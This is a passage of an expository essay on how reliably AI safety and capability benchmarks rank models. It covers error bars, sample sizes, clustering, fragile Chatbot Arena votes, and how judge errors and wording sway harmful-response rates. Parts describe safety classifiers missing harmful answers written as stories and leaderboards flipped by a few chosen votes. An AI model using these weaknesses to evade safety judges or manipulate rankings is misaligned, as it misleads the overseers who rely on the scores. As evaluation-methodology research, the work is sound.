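
The models hardest to rank against each other tend to be at the top. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, found that comparisons on one knowledge benchmark were least secure among the ten best models and became more secure on average as lower-ranked models were included. Oh wants to keep benchmarks but change the claims that researchers base on them. "State of the art" suggests that a model wins by a meaningful margin on most tasks, so researchers who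 have shown only that a model has the best average should claim no more than that.

Maier-Hein and colleagues took a similar position on medical competitions. They asked whether organisers should announce a winner at all, because competing for first place can lead teams to tune their algorithms to the scoring rules instead of solving the medical problem. But they called competitions essential to their field, and noted that many participants join for the contest. They wanted organisers to publish the full design in advance, and scientific societies to certify competitions by the quality of their evidence, much as clinical studies are graded in medicine.

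Some evidence suggests that a ranking can stay nearly the same even when the scores change. ImageNet tests how well models recognise what is in a photograph. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) retested ImageNet models on newly collected photographs. On one of the new test sets, the 12 best models all scored lower, but none moved by more than one place in the ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more generally that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to error rates on other photographs, but that the ranking is a better guide because models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on other image benchmarks.

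### The numbers answer different questions

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue for the validity view using attack success rates. A rate describes only what happened in one set of tests, but people who compare two rates want to know about the quantities behind them, such as how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed against each system. The comparison therefore makes sense only if the two quantities are comparable and each rate measures its own quantity accurately, and error bars don't show whether either condition holds.

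Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for the old, the comparison would be worthless, and adding a million patients would make both figures more precise without making them comparable.

Chouldechova and colleagues find that some published AI research compares scores measured in different ways, a mistake that would be absurd in medicine. One team may ask for a single answer to each harmful request, while another asks for 50 and counts the request as a failure if any answer is harmful. A model with a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time would have a failure rate of about 2% on the first test and 64% on the second.

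Trusting only the order does not avoid the problem, because ranking is still a form of measurement. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) makes this point about software that works out which words in a text refer to the same thing. In its example, one program beat another on four of five unfamiliar test sets but lost on the fifth. The program that won on the fifth tended to pick out fewer words in general, and the people who labelled that set had marked only certain kinds, so a weakness may have put it ahead. Maier-Hein and colleagues add that even a robust ranking can rest on a difference too small to matter to patients.

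### How the views fit together

All three views can be right about the same leaderboard. Suppose the best of 12 chatbots beats the worst by 40 points under every reasonable harness, but the top three swap places from one harness to the next. Suppose also that every request is a single message. In that case, the best chatbot is better than the worst at this test, nobody can tell which of the top three is best, and the ranking provides little evidence about safety in long conversations.

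In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges scored nine models on requests from scientists and ranked them in nearly the same order. But two of the judges gave two models a score of at least 8, a fixed reference point on the scale, while the third gave no model a score that high. A laboratory could therefore rely on these scores more safely to choose the best of the nine than to decide whether any was good enough.

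The researchers' statements are compatible with this. Beyer and colleagues endorse Miller's call for error bars, and Miller takes no position on the merits of particular tests. Parupudi wants leaderboards to print a range of scores for each model, along with the harness used. The main disagreement is over how much of a typical ranking would remain after these corrections, and it depends on five points.

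### Five points of dispute

One question is whether there is enough data. If the tiers view is right, the intervals should narrow as evaluators add items, and models that were clearly apart should stay in order. *Pander Score* (2026), a benchmark of how far models defer to users' beliefs, reports that nearly all of 138 pairs of models that were significantly apart kept their order when the researchers redrew the items. That is weak evidence, because the researchers had selected those pairs for being far apart on the same items. Stronger evidence is that no pair reversed when they left out any one of the seven subject areas. If larger benchmarks still gave a different order under each harness, that would favour the arbitrary-choice view. More data cannot count against the validity view, because on that view a benchmark can be precise and still measure the wrong thing.

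A judge's errors affect a ranking only if they differ between models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions could change harmful-response rates by up to 24.2 points, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in ratings on the AILuminate benchmark to the judges. Neither figure shows how often two models would swap places in a ranking. But when a judge does favour one model, adding test items cannot correct the bias, as Anand (2026) shows in *Ask Which, Not How Good*.

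Results from several judges could therefore support any of the views. They would support the tiers view if changing the judge reordered only statistically tied models, as in *Pander Score*. They would support the arbitrary-choice view if equally accurate judges picked different winners even though each judge's scores clearly separated the models. They would support the validity view if the judges agreed but human experts found that all of them had misread the same model's answers.

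How much harness changes matter depends on whether the competing setups really are equally good. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring software that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, rankings under different wordings usually agreed far better. If repairs like this remove most of the swaps, that would support the tiers view, because the faulty harness was never a defensible choice. Parupudi's view would be stronger if models with clearly different scores still swapped places after the software read every answer correctly. Parupudi leaves open how many of the changed results were wrong answers and how many were answers the software couldn't read. If most were unreadable, the test was partly measuring whether models followed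 a format, which would support the validity view.

The dispute over aggregation depends on what the ranking is for. A mean and a worst-case figure serve different purposes, so different winners under the two support the validity view. If several rules suit the purpose equally well but produce different winners, the choice between them is arbitrary. If the rules change only the order of models within a tier, the tiers view still holds. Oh checked three properties that readers expect of a winner, such as winning on most tasks, and found at least one missing in more than half of the comparisons between top models on ten leaderboards. Using more tasks didn't help on the benchmark where Oh tried it. This is partly built into the checks, since a model that wins half of 7 tasks wouldn't be expected to win a larger share of 57.

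The remaining point is whether the compared rates measure the same thing. Researchers can test this by scoring both models again under a single definition. The result supports the validity view if a gap much larger than its error bar disappears or reverses, and the tiers view if the gap survives. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when a reader compares figures from two separate papers. Models on a single leaderboard usually take the same test, although the judge may still treat them differently. Evaluators need to settle this point before the other four, because if one rate counts single answers and the other counts the worst of 50, more items and better judges will only give a more exact comparison of two different things.

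## Whether there is enough data to separate close models

Even when two models take the same test under the same definition, their results may be too close to rank. The difference needed to rank them depends on the number of items and on how often exactly one of the two models fails. We can calculate it for chatbots A and B, which gave harmful answers to 20 and 26 of the same 400 requests.

### The error in a gap

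The calculation that gave A's lead over B a standard error of about 1.3 points works for any two models. It scores each request +1, −1 or 0, so the average score is the gap, g, and the average squared score is the discordance, d. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, or d − g². With n items,

standard error = √((d − g²) / n)

Miller gives a general version for scores of any kind.

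Many readers instead check whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap. A's interval runs from 2.9% to 7.1% and B's from 4.1% to 8.9%. At failure rates like these, the intervals would separate only if the gap exceeded about 4.6 points. This check is too strict, because A's true rate is unlikely to be at the top of its interval while B's is at the bottom. Treating the results as independent samples lowers the threshold to 3.2 points, and the paired formula lowers it to 2.5. Pairing helps because A and B share ten failures, which don't affect the gap. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only one or two.

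Readers can't do this calculation when evaluators publish only total scores. If they know only that A failed 20 times and B failed 26 times, they can't tell whether the discordance is 1.5% (B fails wherever A does, and on six more requests) or 11.5% (they never fail on the same request). In the first case the gap is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is safer. In the second it is 0.9 standard errors, which is hardly any evidence. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish the difference between each pair of models, along with its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

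### How many requests it takes

Power is the probability that a test will find a real gap of a given size statistically significant. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are what it takes to reach significance, and the other 0.84 are a margin that allows for bad luck in four draws out of five. Setting g equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

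n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

If the true gap between A and B is 1.5 points and their discordance is 6.5%, this comes to about 2,260 requests. With the original 400, the power is about 22%, so an evaluator would usually find no significant difference even though A is safer. An evaluator who did find one would overstate the gap, because only observed gaps above 2.5 points would be significant.

Detecting a gap half as large at the same discordance takes about four times as many requests, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. Miller uses a similar calculation to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, enough to detect a three-point gap under his assumptions. A and B have lower discordance than he assumes, so about 560 requests would be enough to detect a three-point gap between them.

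Research papers on safety methods often rely on smaller tests. Suppose a paper tests a new method and an old one on 100 requests, and the new method's failure rate is three points lower, with a discordance of 10% between the two. The standard error is 3.1 points, slightly more than the gain. Under a flat prior, which treats all possible gaps as equally plausible before the test, the probability that the old method is better is about 17%. (A lead of exactly three requests requires an odd number of discordant ones. With 11, split seven to four, the probability is about 18%.) Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the same kind of probability, that a claimed improvement is false, for medical imaging papers.

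A flat prior favors the new method because it makes a gain of 30 points as likely as a gain of one. If earlier experience suggests that such methods typically differ by about two points in either direction, the probability that the order is reversed rises to about 30%. Strong independent reasons to expect an improvement would lower that probability. Detecting a true three-point gain with 80% power would take about 860 requests.

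Leaderboards compare many pairs of models at once, so some differences can look significant by chance. If 12 models were equally good, about three of their 66 pairs would still look significantly different at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that tests every pair and corrects for the number of tests, so that a user can't correct only for the comparisons that looked interesting.

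### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The formula assumes that every item is independent of the others. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often break this assumption by running a few scenarios many times. As an invented illustration, take 25 scenarios run 40 times each, for 1,000 runs. Two runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, because some scenarios tempt a model into bad behaviour and others don't. A within-scenario correlation measures this likeness. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of r,

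equivalent independent runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, and the 1,000 runs are worth about 79 independent ones. For a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points, instead of the 1.9 points calculated by treating all the runs as independent. More runs of the same scenarios would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only about 83 independent runs. The same 1,000 runs spread over 100 scenarios would be worth about 270.

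An evaluator comparing two models can recover some of this loss by running both through the same 25 scenarios, subtracting one model's failure rate from the other's in each scenario, and analyzing the 25 differences. The subtraction cancels out any difficulty the two models share, but the comparison still has at most 25 independent results.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three capability tests using Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one, so each question gave about a ninth as much information as an independent question would. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.1 times on another reading test. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the correlation from their own results, because no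 single correction fits every benchmark.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several wordings, so it resamples whole questions rather than individual wordings. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is half of what it should be, an evaluator needs four times as much data to achieve the reported precision.

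Repeating each question removes some noise, since a model may answer it differently each time. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.6 points, because the questions themselves would still be a random sample.

### Small tests and rates near zero

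Most error bars on AI benchmarks rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy was set in advance. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

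The method goes wrong much more seriously when a model never fails, which is common in safety tests. Zero harmful answers to 100 requests give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never give a harmful answer. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of 100 safe answers also contains only safe answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. The Wilson interval for zero harmful answers to 100 requests is 0% to 3.7%. An evaluator would need about 380 requests without a harmful answer to bring the upper limit below 1%.

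Low failure rates make ranking harder too. Suppose model E fails on none of the 100 requests and model F fails on two. E ranks first, but if the two models were equally safe, both failures would come from the same model half the time. For a difference to be significant at the 5% level, the worse model must fail at least six requests that the other passes, even if the other model fails none. Benchmarks therefore need more requests as models become safer. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 4,700 requests if the models never failed on the same one.

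Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of independent items, but they point out that evaluators often split a large benchmark into categories and report each separately, which produces many small tests. Clustering makes the uncertainty in small tests even harder to estimate. In their simulations, even standard errors corrected for clustering were too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size. An evaluator with 25 scenarios should therefore be somewhat cautious even about a corrected standard error.

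Bayesian intervals require assuming in advance which failure rates are plausible, and critics object that this choice can be arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of a poor assumption by simulating models much better or worse than the flat prior suggests. The Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as accurate as the usual ones.

### What happens when researchers change the test items

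Yauney and colleagues tested how small a benchmark can get before it misorders models. Using the published results of several hundred models on four capability benchmarks, they selected small subsets of the questions and checked whether each subset ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They called a subset reliable for a given gap between models if the order matched at least 80% of the time.

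Ten questions were too few to reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark of about 12,000 questions, however the questions were chosen. On GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, the limit was 6.5 points. Reaching these limits required methods that pick especially informative questions. Ten questions chosen at random from MMLU, an older knowledge benchmark, could reliably order only models at least 20 points apart. With 250 questions, careful selection had little advantage left, and every method could reliably order models two points apart.

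That is far fewer questions than the power formula gives, because the standard is looser. Two models come out in the right order 80% of the time if the gap between them is 0.84 standard errors. Showing that the gap is statistically significant with 80% power requires it to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 11 times as many questions. A developer who checks dozens of training runs may accept the wrong order one time in five, but a buyer who has to choose between two models once may not.

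Reliability also depends on which models are compared. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. On MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs were within five points of each other, too close for any 25-question subset to rank reliably. With 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were still too close.

A stable overall order can hide an unstable first place, as in the more recent *FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026). It gave 27 models 534 cooking tasks, each of which required choosing three ingredients from eight. A program had already scored all 56 possible choices for each task, so the results didn't depend on a judge. Grok 4.6 came first with 65.1 points out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 65.0.

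Chen and Hayretci then drew 5,000 random samples of 270 tasks, about half the total. The median rank correlation with the full order was 0.952, where 1 means an identical order, but Grok stayed first in only 46.1% of the samples. That percentage is a fair indication of how uncertain first place was on all 534 tasks, because results on random halves of a test vary around the full result about as much as the full result varies around the true one. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Chen and Hayretci could separate only 101 of the 351 pairs of models, and they put the first 16 models in a single group.

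A smaller test can separate more pairs if the models differ more. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested 13 systems on sending customer messages in 12 languages to the right department. With only 322 messages, it separated 55 of the 78 pairs at the 1% level, because some systems scored near 61% and others near 97%. Four systems were statistically tied with the best entry. Khan and Kumar K S state in their abstract that the test can't resolve differences below about four points, a figure that few benchmarks publish.

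Older evidence from ImageNet is more encouraging. In 2019, its 12 best models kept nearly the same order on one set of 10,000 new photographs. If two models differ on a tenth of those photographs, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.3 points, a quarter of the error in the comparison of A and B. Each photograph also had a fixed label, so no judge could treat one model's answers differently from another's.

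*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Hardt that the stability of ImageNet-era rankings hasn't carried over to language models. Those rankings were surprisingly similar across datasets, whereas on modern benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can reorder the rest. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that a large test with fixed answers can produce a lasting order, but not much evidence about safety rankings based on a few hundred judged conversations.

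### A ceiling that more items cannot lift

When a language model scores the answers, more items reduce only part of the error. Anand had nine AI judges score 42 systems (14 models, each under three different prompts) and split the variation in the scores into its sources. Leaving out smaller terms,

reliability = V / (V + I/n + W/j)

V is the variation between systems that reflects real differences in their average scores. I is the variation from items that happen to suit particular systems, and W is the variation from judges that favour particular systems. If a benchmark has n items and j judges, adding items shrinks I/n but doesn't change W/j. With a single judge, reliability therefore can't exceed V/(V + W), however many items there are.

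On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, this ceiling was 0.798 with judges like the six current models in the panel. Its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether the ceiling falls below the reliability of 0.8 that researchers conventionally ask for. With 30 questions, it would take five such judges to reach 0.8. The ceiling was 0.600 when Anand included all nine judges, one of which he had chosen because it was weak. On two other benchmarks, the current judges had ceilings of 0.829 and 0.918. Every benchmark with a single judge has a ceiling, but it is often high enough to be tolerable.

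With one judge from the full panel and 30 MT-Bench questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With all 80 questions it fell to 0.54, but it would have fallen to about 0.39 if the choice of questions had been the only source of error. Anand found 17 published papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench. Their median gain was 0.17 points, and all 17 gains were below the detectable difference. Those papers used other judges and often other instructions, so this doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

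An evaluator can't detect the ceiling by resampling the questions, as with any consistent bias in a judge. The ceiling limits what the ranking can show about how other judges would order the models.

Anand nearly removed the ceiling by having judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. This raised the ceiling to 0.986, although the test had only 11 systems. Pairwise comparison introduced a different bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can balance this by showing each pair in both orders.

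### Rankings built from votes

Some of the best-known leaderboards also rely on pairwise comparisons, but with users as the judges. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a score, s, and assumes that

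probability that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(s of X − s of Y))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win. Two models can be ranked even if voters never compared them directly, as long as a chain of comparisons through other models links them.

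This scoring method gives extra weight to upsets. A model that loses a match it had a 50% chance of winning falls 0.5 wins short of expectation, while a model that had a 95% chance falls 0.95 wins short. Each of a strong model's rare losses to weak opponents therefore lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

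Most of the other leaderboards Huang and colleagues tested were slightly less fragile. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes on a leaderboard for models that interpret images and 61 of 24,469 on one for models that search the web. The exception was MT-Bench, where it took 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that MT-Bench's expert voters and carefully written questions explain the difference. But MT-Bench also had only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. Replacing human voters with AI judges didn't consistently make rankings more or less fragile.

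In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) analysed the same 57,477 votes, and tried reversing and adding votes as well as removing them. They needed five removals, three reversals or nine additions to change the leader. On a web-design leaderboard with 10,501 votes, Huang and colleagues needed 18 removals and Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179. These counts are rough indications, because both teams use shortcuts to choose the votes and may not have found the smallest number.

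### What removing the worst votes can show

The researchers picked the two votes in 57,477 because they had the largest effect on the ranking. Random changes have almost no effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed, reversed or added 30 votes at random, Kendall's tau with the original ranking stayed close to 1. Even 30 reversals chosen to disturb the order as much as possible lowered tau only to about 0.985.

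On any pass/fail benchmark, this kind of test roughly measures the gap between two models' scores, because the share of items that someone must remove to reverse their order is about the same as that gap, regardless of the benchmark's size. For example, Chatbot A has six fewer failures than B, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Removing seven of the 16 requests that only B failed, or 1.75% of the benchmark, would put B ahead.

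The share of items that must be removed to reverse a ranking therefore shows how small the gap is compared with the whole test, but not whether the gap is real, and it can mislead in both directions. If A led B by 0.1 points on a million requests, with the same discordance as before, the gap would be about four standard errors and almost certainly real, yet removing about 0.1% of the requests would reverse it. On a test of 20 requests, reversing a lead of two failures would require removing three requests, or 15% of the test, although such a lead could easily be luck.

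Any near-tie is fragile in this sense, and Chatbot Arena's top two models were nearly tied. A model that wins 70% of 4,000 votes could easily have won about 29 more or fewer by chance, so a lead that depends on two votes is far too small to establish an order. An ordinary confidence interval for the gap would also show this. Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Most people would still accept that basketball results help show which teams are good.

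But confidence intervals offer little protection against deliberately chosen votes, because they assume that chance decides which votes are in the data. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their search under a stricter rule, which required the lower-ranked model's whole interval to end up above the higher-ranked model's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but the number was often still small. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the order, and removing 19 met the stricter rule.

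The method also helps find votes that deserve a second look. A language model reviewed the two Chatbot Arena votes and judged that neither matched what a typical user would prefer. That doesn't justify deleting them, because every strong model has some surprising losses, and removing only one model's would unfairly raise its score. An organiser could instead write a rule for discarding doubtful votes and apply it to all models.

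Losing a whole model is a more ordinary event, since leaderboards sometimes retire old models along with all their votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential of the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena data, they also removed 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten positions. Retiring a typical model would probably change the ranking less, since they chose this one for its influence.

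## Whether the judge decides which model looks safest

The calculations for chatbots A and B assumed that 20 of A's answers and 26 of B's were harmful. In most safety tests, a program labels answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes can change the models' ranking if they affect some models more than others.

### How a judge labels an answer

The simplest judges search an answer for stock refusal phrases. This takes little compute but is crude, since a model can avoid those phrases and still give no useful help, or use them and still help. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a detector of this kind missed most of the unsafe answers.

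Other judges are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to give a single verdict. One widely used classifier comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The classifier receives a description of the harmful behaviour and the chatbot's answer, and outputs yes or no.

Many evaluators instead use a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Their software puts the request and the answer into a template with a definition of harm, and the model returns a verdict in a fixed format, often with a short reason. Because the model generates the verdict as text, the phrasing of the instructions can affect it.

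*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) also describes judges that work in steps. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, which scores zero, and then rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. Both produce a score between 0 and 1, so someone still has to choose the cut-off above which an answer counts as harmful.

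### Which errors change the order

A judge can raise a false alarm by labelling a safe answer harmful, or it can miss a harmful answer. Suppose A and B each receive 1,000 requests, and a perfect judge would find 50 harmful answers from A and 65 from B, the same rates as before. The table shows how many answers different judges would label harmful.

| Judge | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 65 |
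| Misses 20% of harmful answers and flags 2% of safe ones, for both models | 59 | 71 |
| The same, but misses 40% of B's harmful answers | 59 | 58 |
| The same, but flags 4% of A's safe answers | 78 | 71 |

In the second row the judge makes many mistakes, but A still looks safer. In the third row B moves ahead, perhaps because the judge often misses harmful answers written in B's style. In the last row A's safe answers set off too many false alarms, which might happen if A explains its refusals at length and mentions the dangerous topic. A two-point difference in false alarms affects the results here more than a 20-point difference in misses, because nearly all the answers are safe, which leaves many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss.

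Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general rule, which for harmful answers reads

judged rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers flagged

If both shares are the same for two models, subtracting one judged rate from the other gives

judged gap = true gap × (share of harmful answers caught − share of safe answers flagged)

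The quantity in brackets is Youden's J. For the judge in the second row it is 0.80 − 0.02, or 0.78, so a true gap of 1.5 points shrinks to about 1.2. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends evaluating judges by J, or by a simple rescaling of it, because plain accuracy depends on how many of the test answers are harmful. A judge that labels every answer safe is 95% accurate when 5% of answers are harmful, but its J is zero and it can't distinguish between any two models.

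Some published judges have a very low J. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 answers to disguised harmful queries in Chinese. The best at catching harm, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 64% of the unsafe answers and flagged 12% of the safe ones, which makes J about 0.51. WildGuard caught 23% and flagged 3%, so it would shrink a ten-point gap between models to two points. PolyGuard caught 43% of the unsafe answers but flagged 69% of the safe ones. Its J is negative, and if those error rates were the same for every model, it would turn the ranking upside down. (Most of the reference labels came from other language models, with experts checking samples, so these figures are approximate.)

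When J is positive, the judge can reverse the order of two models only if its error rates differ between them. For A and B, a false-alarm rate about 1.2 points higher for A is enough to do this. If B's true rate were 45%, 40 points above A's, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be more than 30 points higher for A than for B.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), human reviewers found harmful answers from Llama-2 4.2% of the time and from Llama-3 5.0% of the time under one kind of attack, no clear difference. Six of eight automated judges also put the two models within a percentage point of each other. But the HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama-3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that the reviewers counted as harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews.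 The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the reviewers considered harmless, nearly all of them refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. Only the moderation tool's result stayed significant after correction for the number of tests, but a paper that relied on either judge could have reported that one model was safer. All eight judges measured a much higher success rate for a second kind of attack than for the first, by margins of 58 to 91 points.

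Larger reversals are possible. Fiedler had two judge models mark answers to biology exam questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when marking Gemma. For one judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The judges were marking exam answers, not assigning safety labels, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

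An evaluator can estimate a judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers and use them to correct the scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. In Fiedler's biology test, applying one set of error rates to both models made the comparison less accurate, putting Gemma up to 33 points behind when it was actually ahead. A different method, which used labelled answers from each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Evaluators therefore can't rely on human labels of one model's answers to correct another model's score.

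### Style as a source of uneven errors

Models differ in how they write, and this affects some judges' verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed how harmful the answers were.

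Bullet points made little difference to the four judges tested. But when harmful answers were in story form, the share that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12% and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%, while Llama Guard's fell slightly. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the test used only 50 harmful answers, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise amounts to 12 answers. Still, three of these judges would rate a model that tends to answer in narrative form as safer than it is.

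### Twelve wordings of one instruction

Changing the judge's instructions can have as much effect as changing the judge. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang had six models answer each of the 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then labelled every answer under 12 versions of the instructions. In six versions, it had to check the answer claim by claim, and in the other six, it had to assess the answer as a whole. Half of each group also gave it the role of a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three phrasings, and all 12 versions used the same definition of harm.

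| Model | Harmful-response rate, lowest and highest | Places across the 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 1 to 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 2 to 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 3 to 5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 4 to 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 6 |

Tied models share the better place. Small changes in phrasing caused most of the movement. DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% with a version that began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% with one that began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

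The models' ranking changed much less than their rates, because instructions that made the judge stricter usually raised the rates of most models together. Kimi K2.5's highest rate is above DeepSeek's lowest, but no single wording of the instructions gave Kimi a higher rate than DeepSeek. Comparing models judged under the same instructions is therefore much more reliable than comparing rates from two papers that used different ones.

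Kendall's tau between the rankings from each pair of wordings averaged 0.89. With six models, reversing a single pair gives 0.87, so on average fewer than one pair changed order. Most of the swaps were among GLM-5, Claude Sonnet and Kimi, which ranked in the middle.

Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, with MiniMax safest and DeepSeek least safe. The bootstrap results support this only for DeepSeek. The order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of resamples, so MiniMax may not rank first under every wording.

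But that percentage overstates how unstable the order of close pairs is, because it counts a resample as a reversal if any two of the 12 wordings disagree about the pair. MiniMax and GPT-4.1 tied at 4.2% under one wording, and a single tie like that can produce a reversal in about half the resamples even if the other 11 wordings always agree. Under the six wordings that asked for an overall assessment, MiniMax's rate never exceeded 0.5% and GPT-4.1's never fell below 3.9%. MiniMax's lead is therefore clear under those six wordings, but doubtful under some of the claim-by-claim ones.

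Zhang also spread the 12 wordings over three judge models, which lowered the average tau to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. This experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 labelled the most answers harmful, but it was given the four wordings that had produced the highest rates when Claude Sonnet used them. All three judges were among the models being ranked, and Zhang didn't test whether they favoured their own answers.

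Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, which accounts for 100 of the 400 requests. The harmful-response rate in that category varied by 39.6 points across the wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. It did not vary for harassment, where the judge found no harmful answers. Because copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, its variation moves the overall rate by about ten points, which is most of the 13.4 points by which the average model's rate varied. Zhang suggests that harm is hard to judge in cases such as a paraphrase of a protected text. A buyer worried about weapons could reasonably set the copyright results aside and get a much steadier measurement.

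### How often judges agree with people

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. They tested judges on a set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 51% to 59% of the time.

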